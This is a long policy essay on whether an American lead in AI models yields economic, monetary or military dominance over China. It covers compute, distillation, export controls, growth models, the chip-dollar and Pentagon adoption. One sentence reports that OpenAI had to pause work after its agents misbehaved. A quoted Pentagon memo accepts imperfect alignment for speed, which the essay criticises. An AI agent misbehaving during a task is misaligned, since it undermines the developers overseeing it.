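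More compute doesn't speed up research in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. If that is right, the Chinese lag should be growing quickly. But it has been roughly steady for the past two years, which suggests that Parrack's estimate is too high or that Chinese developers are getting much of their progress from sources other than their own research.

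One possible source is foreign data centres. Chinese companies will have rented computing power equal to about a million H100s from foreign cloud services in 2026, and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei will produce. The United States can try to cut off these rentals. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes moves in November 2026 to stop smuggling, renting abroad and distillation all at once. If they work, the next year will be a much better test of what China can do alone.

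A lack of electricity could weaken the American advantage, because chips need power to run. Graylin says China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. JPMorganChase calls hardware the clearest American advantage, but says a shortage of energy and dependence on foreign suppliers limit it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a lead will grow by itself depends on AI doing AI research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

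Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Its own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90 percent of its code contributions.

Agents can do much of the work without speeding up the result, since people may still have to wait for computers or check what the agents did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the speedup more directly. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution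 probably accounts for most of the increase. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how solid the finding is.

At twice the old pace, a six-month lead contains about as much progress as a year's lead once did. This supports the strong version of Michael's claim better than anything available when Aschenbrenner wrote. But it doesn't show that the lag in months will grow. Chinese researchers also use AI, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as the best model that American companies were selling three months earlier. Over time the speed-up should favour whoever has the compute to run the most AI researchers and experiments.

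Going faster can also cause delays. According to Parrack, OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, pauses it had to impose after its agents misbehaved, and a release it cancelled. Competitors can use such delays to catch up.

### How distillation closes the gap

Distillation lets a follower skip some of the leader's most expensive work. Engineers call the model they copy the teacher and the one they train the student. The process usually goes like this:

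1. The student's developer gathers a large set of questions, especially about skills its own model lacks.
2. It puts them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running any computer code to see if it works.
4. It trains the student on what is left, adjusting the student's parameters so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers.
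5. It tests the student, looks for remaining weaknesses, and starts again with new questions.

The owner of the teacher model can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or refusing customers from certain countries. But a distiller's questions can look much like those of an ordinary business.

Elbaum illustrates the savings from distillation with a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable model for $600, while Meta's Llama had cost $82,000 to train. This comparison overstates the savings because the Stanford researchers started from Llama itself and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions, so their $600 came on top of what Meta had already spent. Distillation still requires a good base model, and training a frontier one takes a lot of compute.

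Distillation also can't start until the teacher model is available, and it passes on that model's abilities without revealing how its developer will build the next one. It therefore helps a competitor stay within a few months of the leader but does little to help it get ahead. Elbaum suggests that the Pentagon should take advantage of the delay by getting exclusive use of important new models before their public release.

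Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), identifies an advantage that may be harder to copy. Companies that run their own models for millions of customers can keep training them on customer feedback, while a company that publishes its model's parameters sees much less of how people use the model. He also thinks the long-run outcome depends more on economics than on the models' capabilities, because a company needs revenue from AI to fund its next investment.

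It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Elbaum calls it a major driver. Graylin replies that nearly all developers, including American ones, distil each other's models, and that more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers come from researchers in China. Both can be right, since a developer needs skilled researchers to make good use of another model's answers.

### Published methods and theft

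Chinese companies usually publish detailed papers about their methods with each major release, and American companies can read them. American businesses also build on Chinese models directly. The company behind the coding tool Cursor presented a model as its own advanced work, but the model was a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Leading American developers publish less, so this exchange probably helps the United States more than people assume. It also means a Chinese breakthrough would be unlikely to give China a long lead unless Chinese companies stopped publishing.

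Theft could close the gap much faster, because anyone who copied a frontier model's parameters would have the whole model at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight, and says that frontier companies are not on course to protect themselves from a hostile state without help. Graylin mentions both the accidental leak of the source code of Anthropic's programming tool and reports that unauthorised people got access to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding security flaws.

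If China stole a leading American model, it would still need chips to run it. With a seventh or a ninth of the United States' compute, China could run far fewer copies and do less research towards the model's successor. The theft would remove the American lead in models, but the United States would still have more compute and could pull ahead again. Compute is therefore a more durable advantage than having the best model, as long as the chips stay out of China.

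### Export controls and the H200

The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Graylin argues that the controls have backfired, because they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry while the gap between American and Chinese models shrank. The controls have not stopped Chinese companies from making good models. But for much of that time those companies could use stockpiled parts, smuggled chips and rented data centres, so their success doesn't show what effective controls would do. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the chip shortage will hold Chinese companies back more from now on.

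The Trump administration loosened the controls in December 2025, when it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Between then and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than three times the 250,000 that Michael gave the Senate as an upper limit that month, though he may have meant a narrower group of chips.

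The chips were slow to arrive. The licence records mark them "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China. Beijing was also holding up imports. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

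In November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold China $2.4 billion worth of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in its latest quarter. It had since stopped shipping them, even though it still had American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an assumed $25,000 each, those sales would amount to about 96,000 chips. The same week, reports emerged that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

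An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so if all 879,000 licensed chips had been H200s, their computing power would have roughly equalled that of Huawei's entire output for 2026, but been less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

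Licences on this scale are hard to reconcile with the claim that the winner takes all. Michael defended the sales to Slotkin by saying that they keep Chinese developers on American technology. That could make sense even in a high-stakes race, because the United States could cut off the supply at a decisive moment. But this works only if China lets itself become dependent, and Beijing's import limits suggest that it saw the danger. Even after a cutoff, China would keep the chips it had already bought.

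The sales are easier to explain if American officials don't have a settled view of the stakes. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration put more weight on denying China technology because it thought the consequences might be irreversible if China reached AGI first, while the Trump administration no longer bases its policy on any single assumption about AI. A government can sensibly hedge when it doesn't know how the technology will develop. Michael's claim doesn't allow for that doubt, but the government he serves has not acted as though the claim were certain.

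## Whether a lead in AI brings economic dominance and keeps the dollar on top

A lead of three to nine months can make a country economically dominant only if AI adds enormously to growth, or if other countries take much longer than that to get the same benefits. Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will add. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) gives forecasts ranging from Dario Amodei, who projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, to the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects about half a percent of extra growth in total over a decade. The forecasts differ this much because they use different models of how AI affects an economy.

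### The cautious model

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of existing work tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024), he estimated that AI would meaningfully affect only 4.6 percent of tasks in the US economy within a decade, with an average gain of about 14 percent on those tasks. Total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, would therefore rise by roughly 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.06 percent a year.

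The method rests on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If one part of the economy becomes more efficient, total output rises in proportion to that part's size. *AI Economics* (2026) sets out a fuller version with four factors:

gain ≈ (share of tasks AI can do) × (share of those where using it pays) × (labour's share of costs) × (gain per task)

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, using it is profitable in half of those, labour makes up 60 percent of costs, and the gain per task is 30 percent. The economy would then become 4.5 percent more productive (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3). Over ten years, that would add a little under half a percentage point to annual growth.

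Later estimates are mostly higher than Acemoglu's. *Miracle or Myth?* (2025), by Filippucci, Gal and Schief of the OECD, follows his approach and estimates 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade. According to *AI Economics*, Anthropic has used the same accounting to get 0.7 to 1.8 points, though the company has an obvious interest in a high number.

Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. In 2024 he doubted that large language models would be much use to doctors, and the best models of the time could reliably finish only tasks that take a person a few minutes. If AI affected a larger share of tasks and saved more on each, the same method would give a higher estimate. The method suits modest improvements to existing work, but it leaves out anything nobody could do before, such as designing a drug that no human team would have found.

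Even 1.8 points a year, the top of these ranges, would make an economy only about 20 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. That would be a good result for any country, but a rival that got the same gains a year later would never be more than about 2 percent behind because of the delay.

### What AI has added so far

Most of AI's measurable economic effect has come from building data centres, and only a little from using AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the US economy without the building boom. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP.

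Furman finds that all this extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, which don't count towards American output. The rise in share prices that came with the boom made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6 percent. He calculates that if the boom ended and the share gains vanished, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

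These numbers are much less dramatic than one Furman produced a year earlier. He calculated that without data centres and information technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). That calculation removed the investment but not the imports that went with it. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that AI's contribution to growth shrinks once imports are counted. Without the AI boom, some of the money would have gone elsewhere. Private investment in everything else now stands at 16.1 percent of GDP, down from 16.8 percent in 2023–24. The boom has also helped to push up the interest rates that housebuilders and factories pay.

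The evidence that AI has made American workers more productive is mixed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculates that US productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to Fortune (February 2026). His case rests on revised figures that cut the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000. Output kept growing, so output per worker must have risen. Alex Imas also wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that the national data were starting to show gains from AI.

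But Brynjolfsson's figure is for labour productivity, or output per unit of labour. It rises whenever companies give workers more equipment, even if the equipment is no better than before. Federal Reserve researchers point out in Fortune (May 2026) that total factor productivity has barely grown since a burst after the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity looks small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI. They find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, though they still expect it to have large and lasting effects in the end.

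The United States has led in AI since ChatGPT came out in 2022, but has gained little extra output from it. It is early, and models that can do a day's work on their own are very new. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office nonetheless included expected productivity gains from AI in its forecasts for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* estimates that the federal government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the higher productivity turns out to be temporary.

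### Growth that feeds on itself

American growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year for more than a century, through electrification, modern chemistry and computers, as a sceptic notes in the debate published as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* Those who expect AI to break the pattern think it could replace workers where earlier inventions only helped them. A standard equation for an economy's output shows why this would matter so much:

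*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, output rises by only 23 percent (2^0.3 = 1.23). Further investment adds less and less output because there are fewer workers for each machine.

If AI and robots can do everything workers do, a country can build more labour just as it builds more capital. When it doubles both, output doubles, and it can invest the proceeds in doubling them again. AI researchers would also be raising productivity (*A*), so each doubling would take less time than the last. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) calls growth "explosive" when the world economy grows by 30 percent a year, which doubles it every two or three years. The world economy has grown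 by about 3 percent a year since 1900.

The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all labour. Suppose making something takes 100 hours of work and AI eliminates 50 of them. Output per hour of work doubles, but a more capable AI adds nothing further until it can do some of the remaining work. Much of that work is physical, and robots are well behind chatbots.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of aligning AI. It judges most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth. Growth could also fall between the two models' predictions. In a simulation of 2025 to 2045, RAND, the American research organisation, estimated that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. That would be the fastest growth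 the United States has ever sustained, but still far below 30 percent.

### How much richer a lead makes a country

One way to compare the two models is to calculate how far behind a delay leaves the follower. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the leader begins to grow at 10 percent a year while the follower stays at 3 percent. After one year the follower gets the same technology and also grows at 10 percent. The leader is then about 7 percent richer (1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.07), and stays ahead by the same percentage for as long as they grow at the same rate. If AI brings growth of 30 percent instead, the same delay leaves the leader about 26 percent richer (1.30 ÷ 1.03 = 1.26).

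The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's for other delays and growth rates. The slowest rate, 4.8 percent, is the follower's 3 percent plus 1.8 points, the highest of the cautious estimates.

| Leader's growth | 6 months' delay | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% a year | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| 10% a year | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.93 |
| 30% a year | 1.12 | 1.26 | 3.2 | 10 |
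| 100% a year | 1.39 | 1.94 | 28 | 760 |

China's economy is now about 65 percent of the size of America's, by Ding's figure. A one-year delay for China would cut that to 61 percent if AI brought 10 percent growth and to 52 percent if it brought 30 percent. That loss would matter to China, but it wouldn't force China to accept American terms on trade or Taiwan. American dominance would require either a delay of many years or growth far beyond anything on record.

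Ding's argument bears on Michael's because the delay that matters here is China's delay behind the United States in using AI across its economy. That delay could be much longer than the gap between the two countries' best models. It could also be shorter, or China could even be ahead, if it puts slightly worse models to work sooner.

The sum also assumes that the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, but followers have often grown faster. Japan, South Korea and China all outgrew the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. On the other hand, if growth keeps accelerating, the gap between the leader and a follower that stays one year behind will widen every year, because the gap equals the leader's latest year of growth, which is always larger than the year before.

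### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out where accelerating growth would lead. In his simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so a country twice as big as its rival grows twice as fast. The gap then widens without limit, and the largest economy eventually produces more than 99 percent of the world's output without having to attack anyone or break any treaty.

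Davidson then raises objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so the size that matters is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc would need to produce more than half of the world's output to pull away from the rest.

He thinks the United States might become economically dominant, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give America about 70 percent. The comparison is loose because Britain started from a tiny share, while America's 25 percent can't rise eightfold. The United States has a surer route with its allies, since together they already produce more than half of world output. But then the "winner" would be an alliance, and its other members would want a say.

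Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. The leader has to invent each new technology, while everyone else can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it. American companies would also want to sell abroad. Davidson imagines an American AI teaching workers in a German factory to build better robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to ban some of the country's most profitable exports, making Americans poorer in the short run so that foreigners fell further behind.

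He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, deliberate effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way is for America and its allies to extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries. The US government has licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for China, which suggests that it isn't making that effort now.

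*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, uses a simulation to examine the same question. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps widening through economic feedback until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. The model has two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, how much other capital.

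These gaps can feed one another. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the leader's AI, and better AI gets used more widely. Call the strength of the first effect *β* and of the second *ρ*. Left alone, the quality gap would shrink at some rate *a* as rivals copied, and the gap in use would shrink at some rate *b*. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows whenever

*β* × *ρ* > *a* × *b*

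If both gaps would otherwise shrink by about 20 percent a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so the two effects could be fairly weak (a little over 0.2 each) and their product would still exceed it. A country could in principle entrench its lead this way without self-improving AI. It could also spend its extra income on more data centres, which would keep it ahead when hardware is scarce.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of its inputs at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The follower caught up in about 20 percent of runs. The leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. In the remaining runs the gap was still widening after 20 years, but the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

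These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as odds. He let the rate at which a quality gap grows or shrinks by itself range from −0.30 to +0.50, with every value equally likely. Any positive value means that better AI directly speeds up the leader's further progress, which he calls an intelligence explosion. Five eighths of that range is positive, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had an intelligence explosion. More than three quarters of those (1,942) reached the 100-fold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. Wider use alone accounted for just two of the runs that reached it, because the leader usually ran short of hardware first.

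The simulation shows how much the outcome depends on whether AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it. The length of the head start affected how rich the leader became but had very little effect on whether the follower caught up, which is a problem for a policy built around adding a few months to the American lead. Sytsma doesn't present the simulation as a forecast, and it doesn't estimate how likely economic dominance is.

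The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, works reliably and stays under control. Opening a 100-fold gap over 20 years would mean growing about 26 percentage points faster than the rival every year, so other governments would have plenty of time to notice.

### Who keeps the profits

A country can build the best AI and still see much of the benefit go abroad, because competition tends to pass the gains from a new technology on to its users. The Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

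Manidis and Roberts (2026), in *The Commanding Heights*, expect the makers of AI models to fare badly in the same way. They argue that each new frontier model becomes a commodity within months, and that the lasting wealth will go to whoever controls the scarce things AI must pass through to be useful. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the men who made the great railway fortunes never built a locomotive. A few historical examples don't prove a rule, but the speed at which open-weight models catch up suggests that frontier companies can't charge high prices for long on any one model, so they have to keep producing new ones.

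Chips are harder to copy, and the American position in them is stronger. Asian factories make most of the world's chips, but US firms earn 70 percent of the industry's profits, according to *Forget petrodollars, 'chip-dollars' show U.S. power now flows from tech dominance* (Ma, 2026). Shareholders have done very well out of this. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and that their combined value has more than tripled. But their share prices depend on expected future profits, which may not arrive.

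Users may gain the most from AI, wherever they live. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large benefits to ordinary households from online shopping and fast internet access. Those benefits barely show up in company accounts, and they reached people in Denmark as well as in California.

Rich countries so far use AI the most. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) finds that Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its population, and Canada 2.9 times as much. If wide use brings growth, AI may widen the gap between rich and poor countries. But neither Singapore nor Canada is in contention to build the best models, so the pattern doesn't suggest that the gains will go to whichever country wins the race. The figures cover only Anthropic's products, which it doesn't offer in China, so they can't be used to compare the United States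 and China.

In Davidson's example of a German factory, who gets most of the gain depends on how many American AI companies bid for the work. A single company could take most of it by charging a monopoly price, but the German firm may keep most of it if several compete. The United States has several such companies, and their rivalry is part of the reason it leads. The US government might have to restrain that rivalry to turn the lead into economic power over other countries.

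### What makes a reserve currency

Michael also said that the winner's currency is the reserve currency. Central banks hold reserves to pay for imports or support their own currencies in a crisis, so they need assets they can sell quickly at a predictable price. A large economy helps provide these but isn't enough. *The dollar's demise has been predicted for 55 years* (Carlsson-Szlezak, Lang and Swartz, 2026) lists the other requirements: deep and open markets in safe assets, freedom to move money in and out, stable laws, consistent policy and geopolitical weight.

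Issuing the world's main reserve currency also has drawbacks. Other countries can build up dollars only if the United States buys more from them than it sells to them. Their demand keeps the dollar expensive, which hurts American exporters, and makes credit cheap, which can feed bubbles. Many governments would rather not have their own currency in that role if it means accepting these drawbacks.

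If China won the AI race, the dollar might well remain the world's main reserve currency for lack of a replacement. China limits how much money people can move abroad and runs a huge trade surplus. For the yuan to take the dollar's place, Beijing would have to give up much of its control over capital and tolerate a stronger currency that made its factories less competitive. Having the best AI models would not remove either obstacle.

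In the last change of reserve currency, the dollar replaced sterling decades after the US economy had overtaken Britain's in total size. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that the US took the lead in the early 1870s. But the United States had no central bank until 1913, and until then its national banks couldn't open branches abroad, so New York had no large market where foreigners could hold and trade short-term dollar assets.

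The First World War made Britain a heavy borrower and the United States a creditor. Barry Eichengreen and Marc Flandreau reconstructed central banks' holdings from the period and found that the dollar first overtook sterling in the mid-1920s, about 50 years after the American economy passed Britain's. The dollar fell back in the Depression. Its position became secure only after the Second World War, more than 70 years after the American economy had taken the lead. Under the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, most countries tied their currencies to the dollar, which was tied to gold.

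AI could shorten such a delay if it made one country many times richer than any other. Otherwise, the history suggests that an economic lead has to last for decades to become a monetary one, and that this also takes new financial institutions and probably a large shock. A nine-month lead in AI models is much shorter, and it is a lead in one technology rather than in the whole economy.

More recent history also counts against the idea that technological leadership decides which currency dominates. The dollar's share of the world's disclosed foreign exchange reserves fell from about 71 percent in 1999 to about 57 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, even though American companies came to dominate internet search, smartphones, cloud computing and AI during that time. Central banks moved much of the money into smaller currencies such as the Canadian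 and Australian dollars. The yuan's share is about 2 percent. Japan led in electronics in the 1980s, but the yen never reached a tenth of global reserves.

Current doubts about the dollar have more to do with politics. New Economy Brief's *De-dollarization* (2026) traces the renewed debate to the Trump administration's erratic economic policies. A reserve currency needs consistent policy, among other things, and a government can fail to provide it even while its companies lead the world in AI. The dollar could also suffer if the government borrows more in expectation of productivity gains that never come.

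### The chip-dollar

In November 2026 Mallika Sachdeva, a currency strategist at Deutsche Bank, made a much better case for Michael's view. According to Ma, she argued that chips are replacing oil as the main support for the dollar. In 1974 Saudi Arabia agreed to price its oil in dollars and invest the proceeds in American assets, especially government debt, in return for American protection of the region. Economists call the result the petrodollar. World trade in chips now exceeds trade in oil and gas, and Asian chip exporters are investing their earnings in American shares.

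Sachdeva concludes that the source of American power is moving "from geopolitical to technological leadership". Michael made a very similar claim to Breitbart three months earlier. Her evidence is that foreigners now buy more than twice as much in American shares as in Treasury bonds, and that the most important makers of advanced chips are in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are all friendly to the United States.

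She also warns that the arrangement is circular. Money from Asian chipmakers flows into the American companies that buy their chips. If customers don't want enough AI to justify the investment, those companies' profits, share prices and chip orders will fall together. American shares are about three times as volatile as Treasury bonds, and technology shares up to ten times. Investors experienced some of this volatility when technology shares sold off shortly before Ma's article appeared. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *В Deutsche Bank увидели в чипах альтернативу нефтедоллару* (2026), a Russian business report, disagreed about how long the chip-dollar would last.

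The argument supports less of Michael's claim than it first seems to. Households and companies buy shares for profit, while central banks hold reserves for safety, and an asset that loses value when AI disappoints is a poor one to hold in a crisis. Money flowing into shares helps keep the dollar central to world finance, but investors could pull it out much faster than central banks would sell their Treasury bonds.

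The chip-dollar also depends more on American chip designs and Asian factories than on who has the best model. A Chinese company that trained the world's best model on Nvidia chips would be adding to the trade that Sachdeva describes. A Chinese chip industry good enough to sell to the rest of the world would hurt that trade, but Huawei is years away from that. The dollar also supports America's position in the AI race, perhaps as much as the race supports the dollar, because foreigners' willingness to hold American assets is helping to pay for the data centres.

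### Michael's history of the 20th century

Michael presented all this as a change from the 20th century, when, he said, military power led to technological dominance and then to economic dominance. The American record doesn't fit that order, because the country's wealth and industry came before its military power and made it possible. The United States had the world's largest economy well before 1900, but in 1939 its army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers and was smaller than those of several minor European powers. Its navy was a partial exception, since a 1922 treaty gave it parity with Britain's. In 1944, American industry produced about 96,000 military aircraft, more than Germany and Japan combined.

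His sequence fits the period after 1945 better. The US armed forces paid for much of the early development of computers, satellite navigation and the network that became the internet, and bought early microchips when hardly anyone else could afford them. Private companies later built enormous businesses on these inventions. Military spending during the Cold War did lead to new technology and then to wealth, but in a country that was already the richest in the world.

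If technology also drove American growth in the 19th century, as Ding's account of machine tools implies, then it isn't new for technology to come before economic power. That doesn't weaken Michael's claim about AI, and may even help it, since he could cite precedents. But the precedents also show how slowly economic power turned into military power. The United States could have afforded the world's strongest armed forces for about half a century before a world war led it to build them.

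## Whether a lead in AI brings military dominance

An AI company can release a new model to most of the world in a day, but the armed forces take longer to start using it. They have to get access to the model, approve it for their networks, connect it to their data and train people. If they use it to design a better missile, a factory still has to build the missile. An American lead of three to nine months can disappear before they finish.

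### The AI Acceleration Strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo that became known as the AI Acceleration Strategy. In it he told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He also launched seven projects, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and hitting it. Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about an enemy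 into new weapons "in hours not years".

The project leaders report to Michael every month, and Hegseth told him to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law.

Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not distinguish between models that summarise documents and models that help to choose targets. Accepting imperfect alignment for the sake of speed may be sensible for the first kind, but for the second it is the trade-off that critics of racing fear most.

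### What the user numbers measure

The department's most visible success is GenAI.mil, a website that gives soldiers, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. James Mazol, one of Michael's deputies, said in September 2026 that about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump returned to office. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel have since used the site.

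Other user counts don't quite match Mazol's. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the 1.5 million users in June as daily users, but Mazol said about half a million people use AI nearly every day. In the same week that Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than his total. The officials were probably using figures from different dates or counting different things.

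Half a million regular users is still one in six of the workforce, which is fast growth for an organisation this size. But the figures count people who log in, and much of that use is office work, such as filling out travel forms. They don't measure whether a ship or a battalion fights better as a result.

### Access and certification

In December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal. ChatGPT and Grok joined nearly nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department had spent months testing ChatGPT's security and approved it only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

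Updates can be much quicker. A Pentagon official quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) said that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Both accounts can be true, because a new supplier needs a fuller review than a new version from an approved supplier.

These delays can matter more than the lead itself. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and the Chinese armed forces adopt each Chinese model a month after its release. Chinese troops are then seven months behind the newest American models. If the Pentagon takes nine months to adopt a model, American troops are nine months behind, and the Chinese have a two-month lead. If the Pentagon takes four days, American troops lead by nearly seven months. The one-month figure for China is a guess, and its armed forces may well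 be slower.

Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with authorisations to operate, the approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Some of these procedures are surely slower than necessary. But an AI model's behaviour can change with each version, so a test of the old version is little evidence of how safe the new one is. An error rate of one in a hundred is tolerable for travel forms but not for telling an airliner from a missile.

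The Barrier Removal Board also can't waive everything. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's Naval Postgraduate School paper for programme managers, discusses the 30-day rule alongside binding requirements that Congress wrote into the 2026 defence act.

### Integration, training and production

Access to a good model doesn't guarantee good results. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil couldn't read the official's email, and the official couldn't build agents on it or connect other software to it. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and other staff have built agents on the site, but it is far larger than most people would expect from a model six months newer.

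Integration is even harder at the front. Most military AI needs an internet connection, which an enemy will try to cut, and the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief. In March 2026, the Army announced a project to develop AI that works without a connection, but the project is at an early stage. Models that fit inside a drone or a radio have to be small, so a lead in the largest models helps less there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Harper's conference audience that the department lacks the compute to put large models into everything.

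People have to change how they work, too. Another official who spoke to Vincent refuses to look at any product that staff haven't run through AI at least once, to force them to learn. In his memo, Hegseth threatens the funding of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. But The Cipher Brief notes that armed forces take years to absorb AI, which makes a lead of a few months nearly meaningless in itself.

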